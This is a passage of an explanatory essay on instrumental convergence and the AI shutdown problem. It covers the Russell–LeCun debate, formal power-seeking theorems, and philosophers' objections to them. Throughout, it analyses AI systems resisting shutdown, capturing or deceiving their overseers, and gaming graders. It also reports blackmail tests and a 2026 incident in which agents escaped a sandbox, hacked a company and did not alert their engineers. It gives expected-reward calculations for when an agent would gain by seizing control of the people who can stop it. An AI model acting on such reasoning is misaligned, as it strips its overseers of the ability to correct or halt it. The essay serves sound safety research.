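A term that subtracted points for human deaths would work better, because killing the sender would trigger the penalty instead of preventing it. But that term would then provide the protection, and the stop signal would add nothing. Designers would also need a reliable way for the robot to detect deaths, and further terms against imprisoning, drugging and deceiving people.

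LeCun also proposed that an autonomous AI's objective should have a "trainable part" that its handlers could use to teach it to behave properly. Of the proposals in the thread, this comes closest to a reward that depends on a human signal. Russell warned against using reinforcement learning with a fixed objective in systems that deal with people, because such a system "will learn how to manipulate the human". An AI that judged the future by its present objective, as in current-RF optimization, might instead resist being taught.

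Arbital explains that writing a shutdown function into the AI's code wouldn't be enough either, because the AI would still have its usual instrumental reason to resist shutdown.

### Retaliation

Zador questioned whether killing the human would be the robot's best plan. He argued that a robot that isn't all-powerful would take a considerable risk by killing people, because they would retaliate. People might also build robots, at least as well armed, solely to stop other robots from killing humans. An all-powerful robot would have endless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch.

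Zador concluded that killing all humans is almost never the best plan. He compared choosing it to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not a natural or likely answer.

Russell replied that Zador had changed the assumptions, which doesn't refute a result about the original model. He added that he also wanted to prevent a robot that nobody could ever switch off.

The threat of retaliation deters a robot with a short task more than one that can keep earning reward for a long time, because the second has more to gain from a successful attack. In the coffee example with γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk per step, if people destroy the robot after a failed attack, it should attack only if its chance of success is above about 97%. The agent in the earlier examples, which can earn reward forever, needs a chance of only about 50% once it has a substitute for the human signal.

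For an agent that needs a human signal, Zador's force field would be a better plan than killing people, as would cutting only the circuit that halts it. His objection therefore somewhat supports the idea that such an agent would let people live, but not the idea that they could still stop it. He also gave no calculation to support his claim of "almost no scenario", which depends on which scenarios are likely.

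### Facebook's objectives

LeCun used his own company, Facebook, to show how people correct a bad objective. He said it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. It had also limited the spread of clickbait and favoured posts shared by friends.

Russell thought this proved his point. Facebook's platform was not especially intelligent, but it was very powerful because it reached billions of people for hours every day, and the company had still given it the wrong objective. Facebook was able to reset it, but Russell assumed the platform was now maximising another fixed objective, inside a corporation that was itself maximising profit.

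LeCun found the story unremarkable because nobody can predict every effect of an incentive and people correct incentives when they cause harm. He disagreed with Russell about how likely people were to accidentally build a machine that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and whose objective they could no longer change.

The example partly supports both Russell and LeCun. A capable company chose an objective it later had to abandon, as Russell would expect, and its engineers were able to change it, as LeCun would expect. But the platform had no means of resisting them, so the example can't show whether people could correct a machine that would lose reward if they did. It also doesn't apply to a machine that kills people before they can correct it.

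LeCun also claimed that people would have to design an existential threat deliberately. Russell offered climate change as a counterexample. He said that nobody created fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity, but that the companies pursued profit and outmanoeuvred the people who tried to stop them.

### Bengio's summary and Turner's criticism

Bengio thought the disagreement came down to whether people can handle value misalignment, the gap between what a machine pursues and what people want. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving it, while Russell was not. Bengio's figure was illustrative, but a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. He also worried that somebody might release a dangerous AI out of stupidity or greed even if others knew how to build a safe one. He added that as machines become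 more powerful, their mistakes do more damage and leave people less time to react, so LeCun's method of correcting problems as they arise becomes less reliable.

Alex Turner, who later wrote an essay on reward, thought the debate was confused. In his view, both sides should have specified the environment and the objectives an AI might plausibly have. They could then have argued about the probability that seeking power would be the best policy, or that training would produce an AI that seeks it. Russell had shown that the probability wasn't zero, and Zador had asserted that it was tiny, but neither had estimated it.

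Turner also criticised LeCun's claim that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones. LeCun's evidence was that orangutans don't try to dominate others. Turner replied that this shows that some intelligent minds don't seek power, but not that instrumental goals are weak, and that engineers might find such minds hard to reproduce. He did think LeCun's remark raised a good question about why machines designed not to seek power should be expected to resemble humans more than orangutans.

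Supporters of the preservation argument would also have to estimate how likely training on a human signal is to produce an AI whose objective only living people can satisfy, but nobody in the exchange discussed this.

### Evolved and designed motives

In their article, Zador and LeCun argued that people associate intelligence with dominance because both helped their ancestors survive. They said natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, whereas designers choose an AI's goals. Russell replied in the thread that this argument misses the point, because his coffee robot has no survival instinct and still switches off the human.

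More recent versions of the objection say that designed goals are too limited to produce this behaviour. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry contrasts evolved creatures, whose goals persist in every situation, with programs, whose narrow goals depend on context. His example in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* is a chess program, which picks moves that help it win but never resists being unplugged just before checkmate.

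Human Progress, which also published the essay, summarises it as saying that properly designed AI has goals that are conditional and under outside control. Boudry recommends goals that apply only while the system is running and always remain subject to further instructions. Such goals would weaken the preservation argument as much as they would weaken Russell's fear. An AI that cares about its task only while it is running loses nothing by being halted, so it has no reason to attack the people who might halt it or to protect the people whose signal keeps it running.

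Boudry also suggests telling an AI that any resistance to shutdown will set its reward to zero. This gives a reward maximiser no reason to obey a shutdown order, because it gets no further reward if it obeys, none if it resists and people catch it, and more if it resists and they don't. The rule could still discourage the AI from disabling its switch before the order comes, when it has future reward to lose, but only if something reliably detected the tampering and could still cut the reward after people were dead.

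Boudry accepts that an AI would come to protect itself if it evolved by natural selection. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper he wrote with Simon Friedrich, discusses how far natural selection can explain the development of advanced AI. Boudry compares current AI development to domesticating animals, because people choose to keep the friendly, obedient systems. He expects this to change if AIs escape and copy themselves without human control, and thinks self-replicating AI should probably be banned.

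Russell has since described another way designed systems could acquire human motives. According to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, he called language models "imitation humans" that learn from text by people who want money, power and survival. He expects the models to end up with the same objectives, and cited blackmail tests like the one with Claude 4 as evidence.

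Boudry thinks those models were continuing a story whose prompt strongly suggested blackmail, though he accepts that such role-play can do real harm. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism, noting that the company email in one test explained how the chatbot could copy itself to another server. Geoffrey Hinton told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise that it needs to survive. This repeats Omohundro's argument and doesn't establish why these models behaved as they did.

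If an AI learns self-preservation from human writing, it could fear the people who control its stop button, whatever its reward was. Human writing also contains much concern for other people, so imitation alone doesn't determine how the AI would treat them.

### The same dispute in 2026

LeCun also dismissed the danger in 2019 on the grounds that almost no existing AI was autonomous, because developers trained systems in advance and the systems then did their tasks without regard to the objective. He said that nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies for an objective in the real world, and that until somebody did, the debate was like arguing about the sex of angels.

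He is now trying to build something closer to such a machine. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that his company, AMI Labs, is developing systems meant to predict the results of their own actions and plan accordingly. He still thinks language models will not lead to human-like intelligence, as he told students in Paris in September, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

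In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents entirely preventable. Even if he is right, his explanation is hard to reconcile with his 2019 argument, which relied on capable developers not making elementary mistakes with safeguards.

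The computer scientist Virginia Dignum also blames developers. In The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*, she argues that software has only the purposes its developers specified, rewarded and tested for, so self-preserving behaviour is evidence of inadequate testing and safeguards. Her argument assigns responsibility, but Russell's coffee robot also has only the purpose its designers gave it, and it still resists being switched off.

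In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio puts more weight on training. He thinks self-preservation may arise as an instrumental goal and that imitating human text may reinforce it. He adds that a model rewarded for human raters' approval can deceive or flatter them.

In the Arabic-language article *رفض الاستسلام الأعمى لأنظمة ذكاء اصطناعي مستقلة*, Bengio calls it a dangerous myth that incidents like the one in July are only cybersecurity problems. He writes that none of the roughly 1,200 agents involved alerted the engineers, although they knew that what was happening broke their safety instructions. Better sandboxes would help, but he expects people to remain a weak point even if the technical defence is perfect, because an AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail them.

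## Philosophical and formal objections to instrumental convergence

LeCun and Zador doubted that competent engineers would build a dangerous machine. Several philosophers question an earlier step in the argument. They ask whether the instrumental convergence thesis predicts what an AI would do at all. Much of their disagreement with the thesis's defenders arises because people use its name for three claims of very different strength.

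### Three claims under one name

Bostrom's definition moves from the idea that certain things would help with many goals to the idea that many agents will pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these and adds a third claim, which the fear of an AI takeover needs:

- Usefulness: having a certain thing, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
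- Pursuit: a wide range of agents would try to get it, after weighing everything else they care about.
- Catastrophe: they would try to get so much of it that humanity would permanently lose power if they succeeded.

Something can be useful to an agent without the agent being likely to pursue it. Very few people who want money want to rule the world, for example. The philosopher Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time more than the wealth and would probably fail. Thorstad adds that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

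The agent from the earlier examples also does not always pursue what would be useful to it. Once it has a substitute for the human signal, it would be better off without people, but it still leaves them in charge if an attempt to seize the control has only a 40% chance of success.

Gallow warns that "will be incentivised" can mean either that something would be valuable to have, which is easy to show, or that trying to get it would be rational, which depends on the drawbacks and risks of trying.

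### What it takes to promote a goal

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, challenges even the usefulness claim. He says Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. He examines probabilistic accounts, on which an action promotes a goal by making its achievement more likely, and accounts based on how well the action fits the goal, and argues that neither kind supports a dangerous form of instrumental convergence.

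One difficulty for any probabilistic account is that a chance is only higher relative to some other chance. Suppose a coffee robot has a 50% chance of delivering the cup if it carries on, 70% if it first buys a faster motor, and 90% if it asks somebody to hold the door. Buying the motor promotes delivery compared with carrying on, but hinders it compared with asking for help.

A defender of Bostrom's thesis can compare the expected utility of every available plan instead of talking about promotion, as the examples with the running agent do. On that comparison, the robot asks somebody to hold the door. This method works for one agent with a known goal and known options, but it is much harder to apply across the wide range of goals and situations that the thesis covers.

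### Counting end states

Alex Turner had complained that nobody in the coffee robot debate had estimated how likely power-seeking was. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), he and four co-authors proved theorems about which choices are best under most reward functions.

Suppose an agent can go through one of two doors. Behind the left door is a single state, being off, where it stays for good. Behind the right door is a room from which it can reach any of three other states and stay there. Each of the four end states has a reward drawn independently from the same distribution. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best one is behind the right door three times in four. An agent patient enough to ignore the extra step through the room will go right in those cases. With 99 states behind the right door, it would go right 99% of the time.

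The theorems don't depend on a particular distribution. Any four different rewards, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3, can be arranged across the four end states in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the largest reward behind the right door. When Turner and his co-authors say that a result holds for "most" reward functions, they mean that it holds for most such rearrangements.

They also define the power of a state s. In Thorstad's restatement, it is

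Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward for being in s now, V(s) is the best return the agent can get starting from s, and E is the average over the possible reward functions. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw. The room has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three. Power in this sense is the ability to do well by whatever goal the agent turns out to have.

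Turner and his co-authors concluded that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. They also conjectured that agents with γ close to 1 tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad objects that the theorems don't establish this conjecture. An agent can keep its options open without disempowering anyone, and could use greater power to help humanity or save the whales if those were its goals. The theorems therefore give some support to the pursuit claim as it applies to avoiding shutdown, but not to the catastrophe claim.

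### Dreamland

Thorstad also uses the counting argument to support the opposite conclusion. Suppose designers replace the off state with Dreamland, a network of states in which the agent only counts sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave them. If Dreamland has ten states and the room still has three, the best of the thirteen states is in Dreamland about 77% of the time.

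Defenders of the theorem could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then designers could make most agents harmless just by offering them Dreamland. Defenders could instead say that a sensible agent would see that the ten states are nearly the same and value them about equally. In that case, the number of states behind a door is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the argument about shutdown relied on that number.

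The best answer is probably that states in the outside world differ in ways that matter to many goals, such as how much coffee or money they contain, whereas different ways of counting sheep are much alike. This is plausible, but it assumes something about what agents want, and the theorem was supposed to hold without any such assumption.

Thorstad also objects that counting rearranged rewards doesn't show how likely an agent is to have them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options multiplies the rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit it. The same may be true of an AI that has learned its values from reasonably good training.

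### Why a human signal is not a random draw

Suppose an agent that needs a continue signal can settle into one of 100 states. It is off in one, runs with people alive in another, and runs in a world without people in the other 98. If the rewards were independent random draws, there would be a 98% chance that the best state was one of those 98.

But if only living people can send the signal, the same fact, that nobody is left to send it, makes the reward zero in all 98 of those worlds. The best state is therefore the one with people in it, however many alternatives there are. Swapping its reward with that of an empty world would describe a different machine, one that is rewarded when no signal is sent.

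Knowing the reward can also make the predicted outcome worse for people. If the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step unless somebody presses "stop", the best state is certain to be an empty one, because the agent gets the full reward in each of the 98 empty worlds but less in the world with people whenever they press.

The count could matter again if nobody knows what goal training has produced, a problem that Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar studied in 2023. In the version that Thorstad discusses, training determines how the agent behaves in situations it has met, and every reward function that fits this behaviour is equally likely. The agent then faces a new choice between shutting down and moving to other new states. Suppose it could stay in any of ten such states, and that their rewards and the reward for being off are all different. Swapping these eleven rewards around doesn't affect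 the fit with training, and being off has the highest reward in only one in eleven arrangements.

Thorstad thinks the assumption of equal likelihood is badly wrong for current systems, because learning carries over to new cases that share the relevant features of old ones. For example, a model that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake merely because it has never encountered one.

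A human signal is a harder case because somebody was alive whenever it arrived during training. A person choosing to press and the circuit closing always occurred together, just as the number on Cohen's magic box always matched the number in the camera. Training might teach an agent a lot about snakes without determining how it values a world where the circuit closes and nobody is alive.

### Random desires

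Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that an AI's desires could be a random sample of all possible desires, and asks what a superintelligent agent called Sia would do. Before we learn anything about Sia, we have no reason to expect her to like any one outcome more than another. She is as likely to like an outcome a given amount more than average as the same amount less, and we can't infer how much she likes one outcome from how much she likes another.

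In a one-off choice between two options with different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. For example, she is as likely to prefer shutting down as carrying on if those are her only options and neither leads to further choices. Gallow finds three biases when Sia has more options or faces a series of choices.

Sia tends to leave less to chance. If an action is equally likely to lead to any of four outcomes, its expected utility is the average of how much she values each, so it is seldom very high or very low. In Gallow's simplest model, it varies half as much as the expected utility of an action with a certain result. The certain action is therefore more likely to be the best or the worst one available.

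She also prefers choices that lead to more choices. Suppose she can take a prize today, which ends the game, or wait and choose from nine others. If nothing else distinguishes the ten prizes, today's is her favourite only one time in ten, so she waits nine times in ten, by the same arithmetic as in the two-door example.

Finally, she tends to keep her desires. Suppose she will choose between a and b tomorrow. If she keeps her desires, she can choose whichever she likes better, but changing them today would make her choose a. Two of the three possible futures therefore require her to keep her desires. If her feelings about all three come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three.

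None of these is a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. With three rounds there are four plans, and three of them start with roulette. If she is equally likely to adopt any plan, she is three times as likely to play in the first round as to take the safe option then.

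The biases can also conflict. In an online reply to a reader, Gallow explained that plans which open up more choices tend to be less predictable, and that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular case. The biases do not clearly favour killing people either. Other agents force decisions on Sia, so a world without people might offer her fewer choices, and attacking people would leave a lot to chance because their response would be unpredictable.

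Gallow thinks critics should look at how he spreads probability over desires. Sia might care about anything, including which button she presses or whether she knows the future. A company would be more likely to build an AI that wanted deliveries, proofs or profits, and such an AI can usually achieve more while it is on. This is a good reason to expect a bias towards survival, but it depends on knowing something about the AI's goal, so it doesn't show that rationality alone would lead an agent to seek survival.

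### When power is worth having

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the thesis. His agents maximise expected utility and also have random goals, but he assumes less about how the goals arise. The random process favours no outcome in advance and can produce any pattern of preferences. The agent almost never likes all outcomes equally. He defines power as the ability to influence how likely different outcomes are.

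In the clearest case, an agent can do everything in one position that it could do in another, and more. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the stronger position. If the extra abilities improve its chances whatever its goals are, as extra money or computing power might, it is practically certain to choose the stronger position and will even accept some risk to reach it.

Survival fits this pattern because a living agent can usually bring about whatever would have happened without it by doing nothing. Tarsney therefore finds some support for survival as a convergent goal where Gallow finds none, seemingly because they describe outcomes differently. For Tarsney, staying alive and doing nothing can lead to the same outcome as death. Gallow's Sia may care whether she is idle or dead, and her random desires may favour either.

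Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can cover all such choices and still predict what an agent with random goals is likely to do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any single outcome, which leaves the other nine equally likely. In another, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. These are the expected utilities:

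| What the agent can do | Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 0.11 | 1 |
| Make one outcome three times as likely | 0.25 | 0.92 |

An agent that is hard to please prefers a position that lets it make its favourite outcome more likely, while one that is easy to please prefers a position that lets it prevent the outcome it dislikes. Nobody can say which position most agents would choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

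Absolute power is an exception, because an agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty is in the best possible position to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. Power that comes close to this is nearly as attractive. The thesis is therefore most informative about an AI with a good chance of near-absolute power, and much less informative about one that has many strong rivals and would run large risks by challenging them.

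Tarsney adds that power need not come at others' expense. If each person in a group of friends will accept any pizza topping another suggests, every one of them has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way. Tarsney does not claim that developers will build AIs with random goals, and he leaves open how hard it will be to give them good ones. But he argues that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. This is also the best reply to anyone reassured that Gallow finds only biases.

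### Escaping the veto

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark defends the worry without relying on random goals. Clark argues that a possible override makes almost any goal harder to achieve for an agent that sees no need for human correction. Clark accepts that Gallow found no general bias towards survival, but replies that any goal that takes time to achieve gives the agent a reason to keep running. Clark also accepts that this argument establishes only the direction of the agent's incentive and not its size, and calls the result "an incentive, not a prediction". Of the three claims, the argument supports the one about usefulness, while the one about pursuit depends on how much the agent would have to give up to escape the veto.

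The more original part of the argument concerns an AI with a kind goal. Suppose it aims to maximise the total welfare of eight billion people, 8,000 of whom can stop it. Killing everyone would defeat its goal, but taking control of those 8,000 and ruining their lives would reduce total welfare by only about a millionth. If removing the risk of being stopped raised expected total welfare by more than that, the AI would do better to take control of them.

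At least 1% of humanity, or 80 million people, would have to hold the veto to deter an AI that could gain 1% of its goal in this way. This calculation assumes that welfare adds up across people, that only the captured overseers suffer, and that the most welfare the AI could achieve equals the population's present total. Clark says the last assumption is a stipulation with no evidence behind it.

An agent that expects its overseers to correct its mistakes has a further reason to leave them free, as in the off-switch game, and this reason doesn't weaken as the population grows. Clark acknowledges that nobody has established how common more confident agents are. The argument also doesn't cover Thornley's agents, which leave some outcomes unranked.

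Clark's main thesis excludes goals that depend on the existence and welfare of the people who hold the veto. An agent that needs a human signal depends on those people's existence but not on their welfare. It would lose by killing them, but could still gain by capturing or deceiving them.

### The missing premises

Thorstad thinks the leading informal arguments fail to establish the catastrophe claim. One is that people will deploy misaligned AIs and that these AIs would disempower humanity. But even an AI that slightly overvalued green tea would count as misaligned, so the argument needs AIs that care far too little about disempowering people, or that care about something else so much that it outweighs everything people would lose.

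Russell imagines a machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad proposed this plan to GPT-4o, which rejected it because of the harm to people. He argues that designers had to write crude goals into older systems, whereas a system that understands instructions and morality this well is much less likely to take a badly worded goal literally. He also doubts that we can learn much from failures in simple systems. One agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests, but any current language model can explain why that would be a mistake.

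This reply is weak because an AI can understand a moral reason without acting on it. The late snapshot of o3 presumably understood promises, but it usually broke them when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. GPT-4o was answering a question about an imagined plan, so its answer doesn't show what a more capable system would do with the power to carry one out.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad also argues that staying on may help an agent achieve one goal but harm it overall. If avoiding shutdown adds 10 to the value of its task but disobeying people subtracts 30 by its own standards, it will shut down. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a similar objection from biology. Scenarios of convergence usually involve one overriding goal that determines everything else, but evolved agents such as humans don't have a single utility function.

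The other gap concerns situations in which leaving the agent running would lead to a catastrophe. A catastrophe would badly set back many goals, so the usefulness of staying on in ordinary situations doesn't show that an agent would resist shutdown when a catastrophe would follow. Anyone who expects resistance has to assume that the agent cares little about human welfare, or that its other goals outweigh that concern.

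Thorstad makes the same objection to Thornley's theorem that an agent will try to prevent a shutdown whenever it prefers what would happen without one. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. A request to shut down can likewise change what an agent prefers. The agent may take the request as a warning that carrying on is dangerous, and may also care about doing what people ask.

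Defenders can supply the missing premise by specifying what the agent values. A machine that values only its reward puts no value on human welfare, so it has nothing to weigh against staying on unless the reward depends on people. The disagreement is then about whether training will produce anything close to such a machine, and Thorstad is right that defenders need evidence that it will. But Thorstad and Gallow argue only that the case for expecting AIs to seek power is incomplete. As Tarsney notes, neither claims to have a full argument that AIs won't seek it.

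### Goals that change

Bostrom and Omohundro also expected an agent to protect its final goal from change. A paperclip maximiser that came to prefer staples would make fewer paperclips, so it should resist the change. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler deny that rationality requires this. The machine makes paperclips while that is its goal and staples once its goal has changed, so it never fails to take the means to the goal it has at the time.

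A wider philosophical debate makes this easier to accept. Way's *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* defends the view that reason requires people either to intend the necessary means to an end or to stop intending the end. Someone who has resolved to run a marathon but refuses to train can become consistent by giving up the marathon.

The best reply is that a maximiser compares whole futures before it acts. Suppose the machine expects to make a million paperclips if it keeps its goal and a thousand if it accepts the change. It makes this choice while its goal is still to make paperclips, so if it always chooses the action with the highest expected value by its present measure, it will refuse. The timing problem therefore has little force against a utility-maximising agent, but it may matter for an AI that is rational in the looser way people are.

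### Two notions of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon criticise a different part of the usual argument. One premise of that argument is that an AI could become intelligent enough to escape human control. The argument also relies on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal.

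Müller and Cannon argue that these steps use the word "intelligence" in two senses. An AI that surpassed people in everything would have general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on whether a goal is worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end. An AI with general intelligence might question its goal of making paperclips, while one with only instrumental intelligence might not be able to defeat humanity.

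One can reply that a machine could reflect on its goal without changing it. It might understand every argument against making paperclips, use those arguments to predict what people will do, and keep making paperclips. To defeat humanity, it would need great skill at planning and persuasion, but it wouldn't have to find moral reasons compelling. AIXI, by definition, plans perfectly and never questions its reward, but nobody can build it. It remains an open question whether very capable systems that people can build would also plan well without questioning their goals.

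### The parity test

The preservation argument also depends on means-end reasoning, because the AI would keep people alive as a means to reward. An objection that defeated all such reasoning would therefore undermine this argument as well as the argument that an AI would kill people.

The hope can also be divided into three claims, each stronger than the last. The first is that living people may be useful to an agent whose reward they send. The second is that the agent would protect them after weighing the drawbacks and the alternatives. The third is that it would protect enough of them, for long enough, for humanity to survive. An agent that kept one elderly operator alive would satisfy the second claim but not the third. Anyone who rejects the inference that AIs will seize power because it is useful has to be equally careful about inferring that they will save humanity because people are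 useful.

The preservation argument's first premise describes a single-minded agent with a fixed goal, so objections to the idea of such an agent affect the argument. As long as the argument starts from one known reward, objections to random goals don't affect it.

| Objection | What it weakens in the case for fear | Effect on the preservation argument |
|---|---|---|
| Sharadin on promotion | Usefulness | Little, because the argument can compare expected returns directly |
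| Gallow on random desires | Pursuit | None while the reward is known |
| Thorstad on Dreamland and rearranged rewards | Pursuit | None while the reward is known |
| Tarsney on positions that no ranking covers | Pursuit, except where near-absolute power is within reach | None, but the exception gives the agent a reason to control people |
| Thorstad on agents with several goals | Pursuit and catastrophe | Weakens it, since other goals may outweigh the signal, though some might favour people |
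| Southan, Ward and Semler on timing | The claim that agents protect their goals | Weakens it for agents that aren't strict maximisers, which may stop wanting the signal |
| Müller and Cannon on intelligence | The idea that a very capable AI could keep any goal | Weakens it, since an AI that questions its goals may stop valuing the signal |

If an AI did stop valuing the signal, it might come to value people for their own sake, or it might lose its only reason to keep them alive. The objections of Müller and Cannon and of Southan, Ward and Semler don't determine which would happen.

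Starting from a known reward also defends the case for fearing such an AI against objections to instrumental convergence. An agent that people can halt only with a stop signal expects 50 with them and 100 without them. An agent that needs a continue signal expects 91 from a small captive group but only 50 from a free population. Neither comparison depends on what most agents want, so Gallow's results about random desires give no reason to doubt them. Someone who relies on a known reward to defend the preservation argument therefore can't dismiss these calculations as speculation about instrumental convergence.
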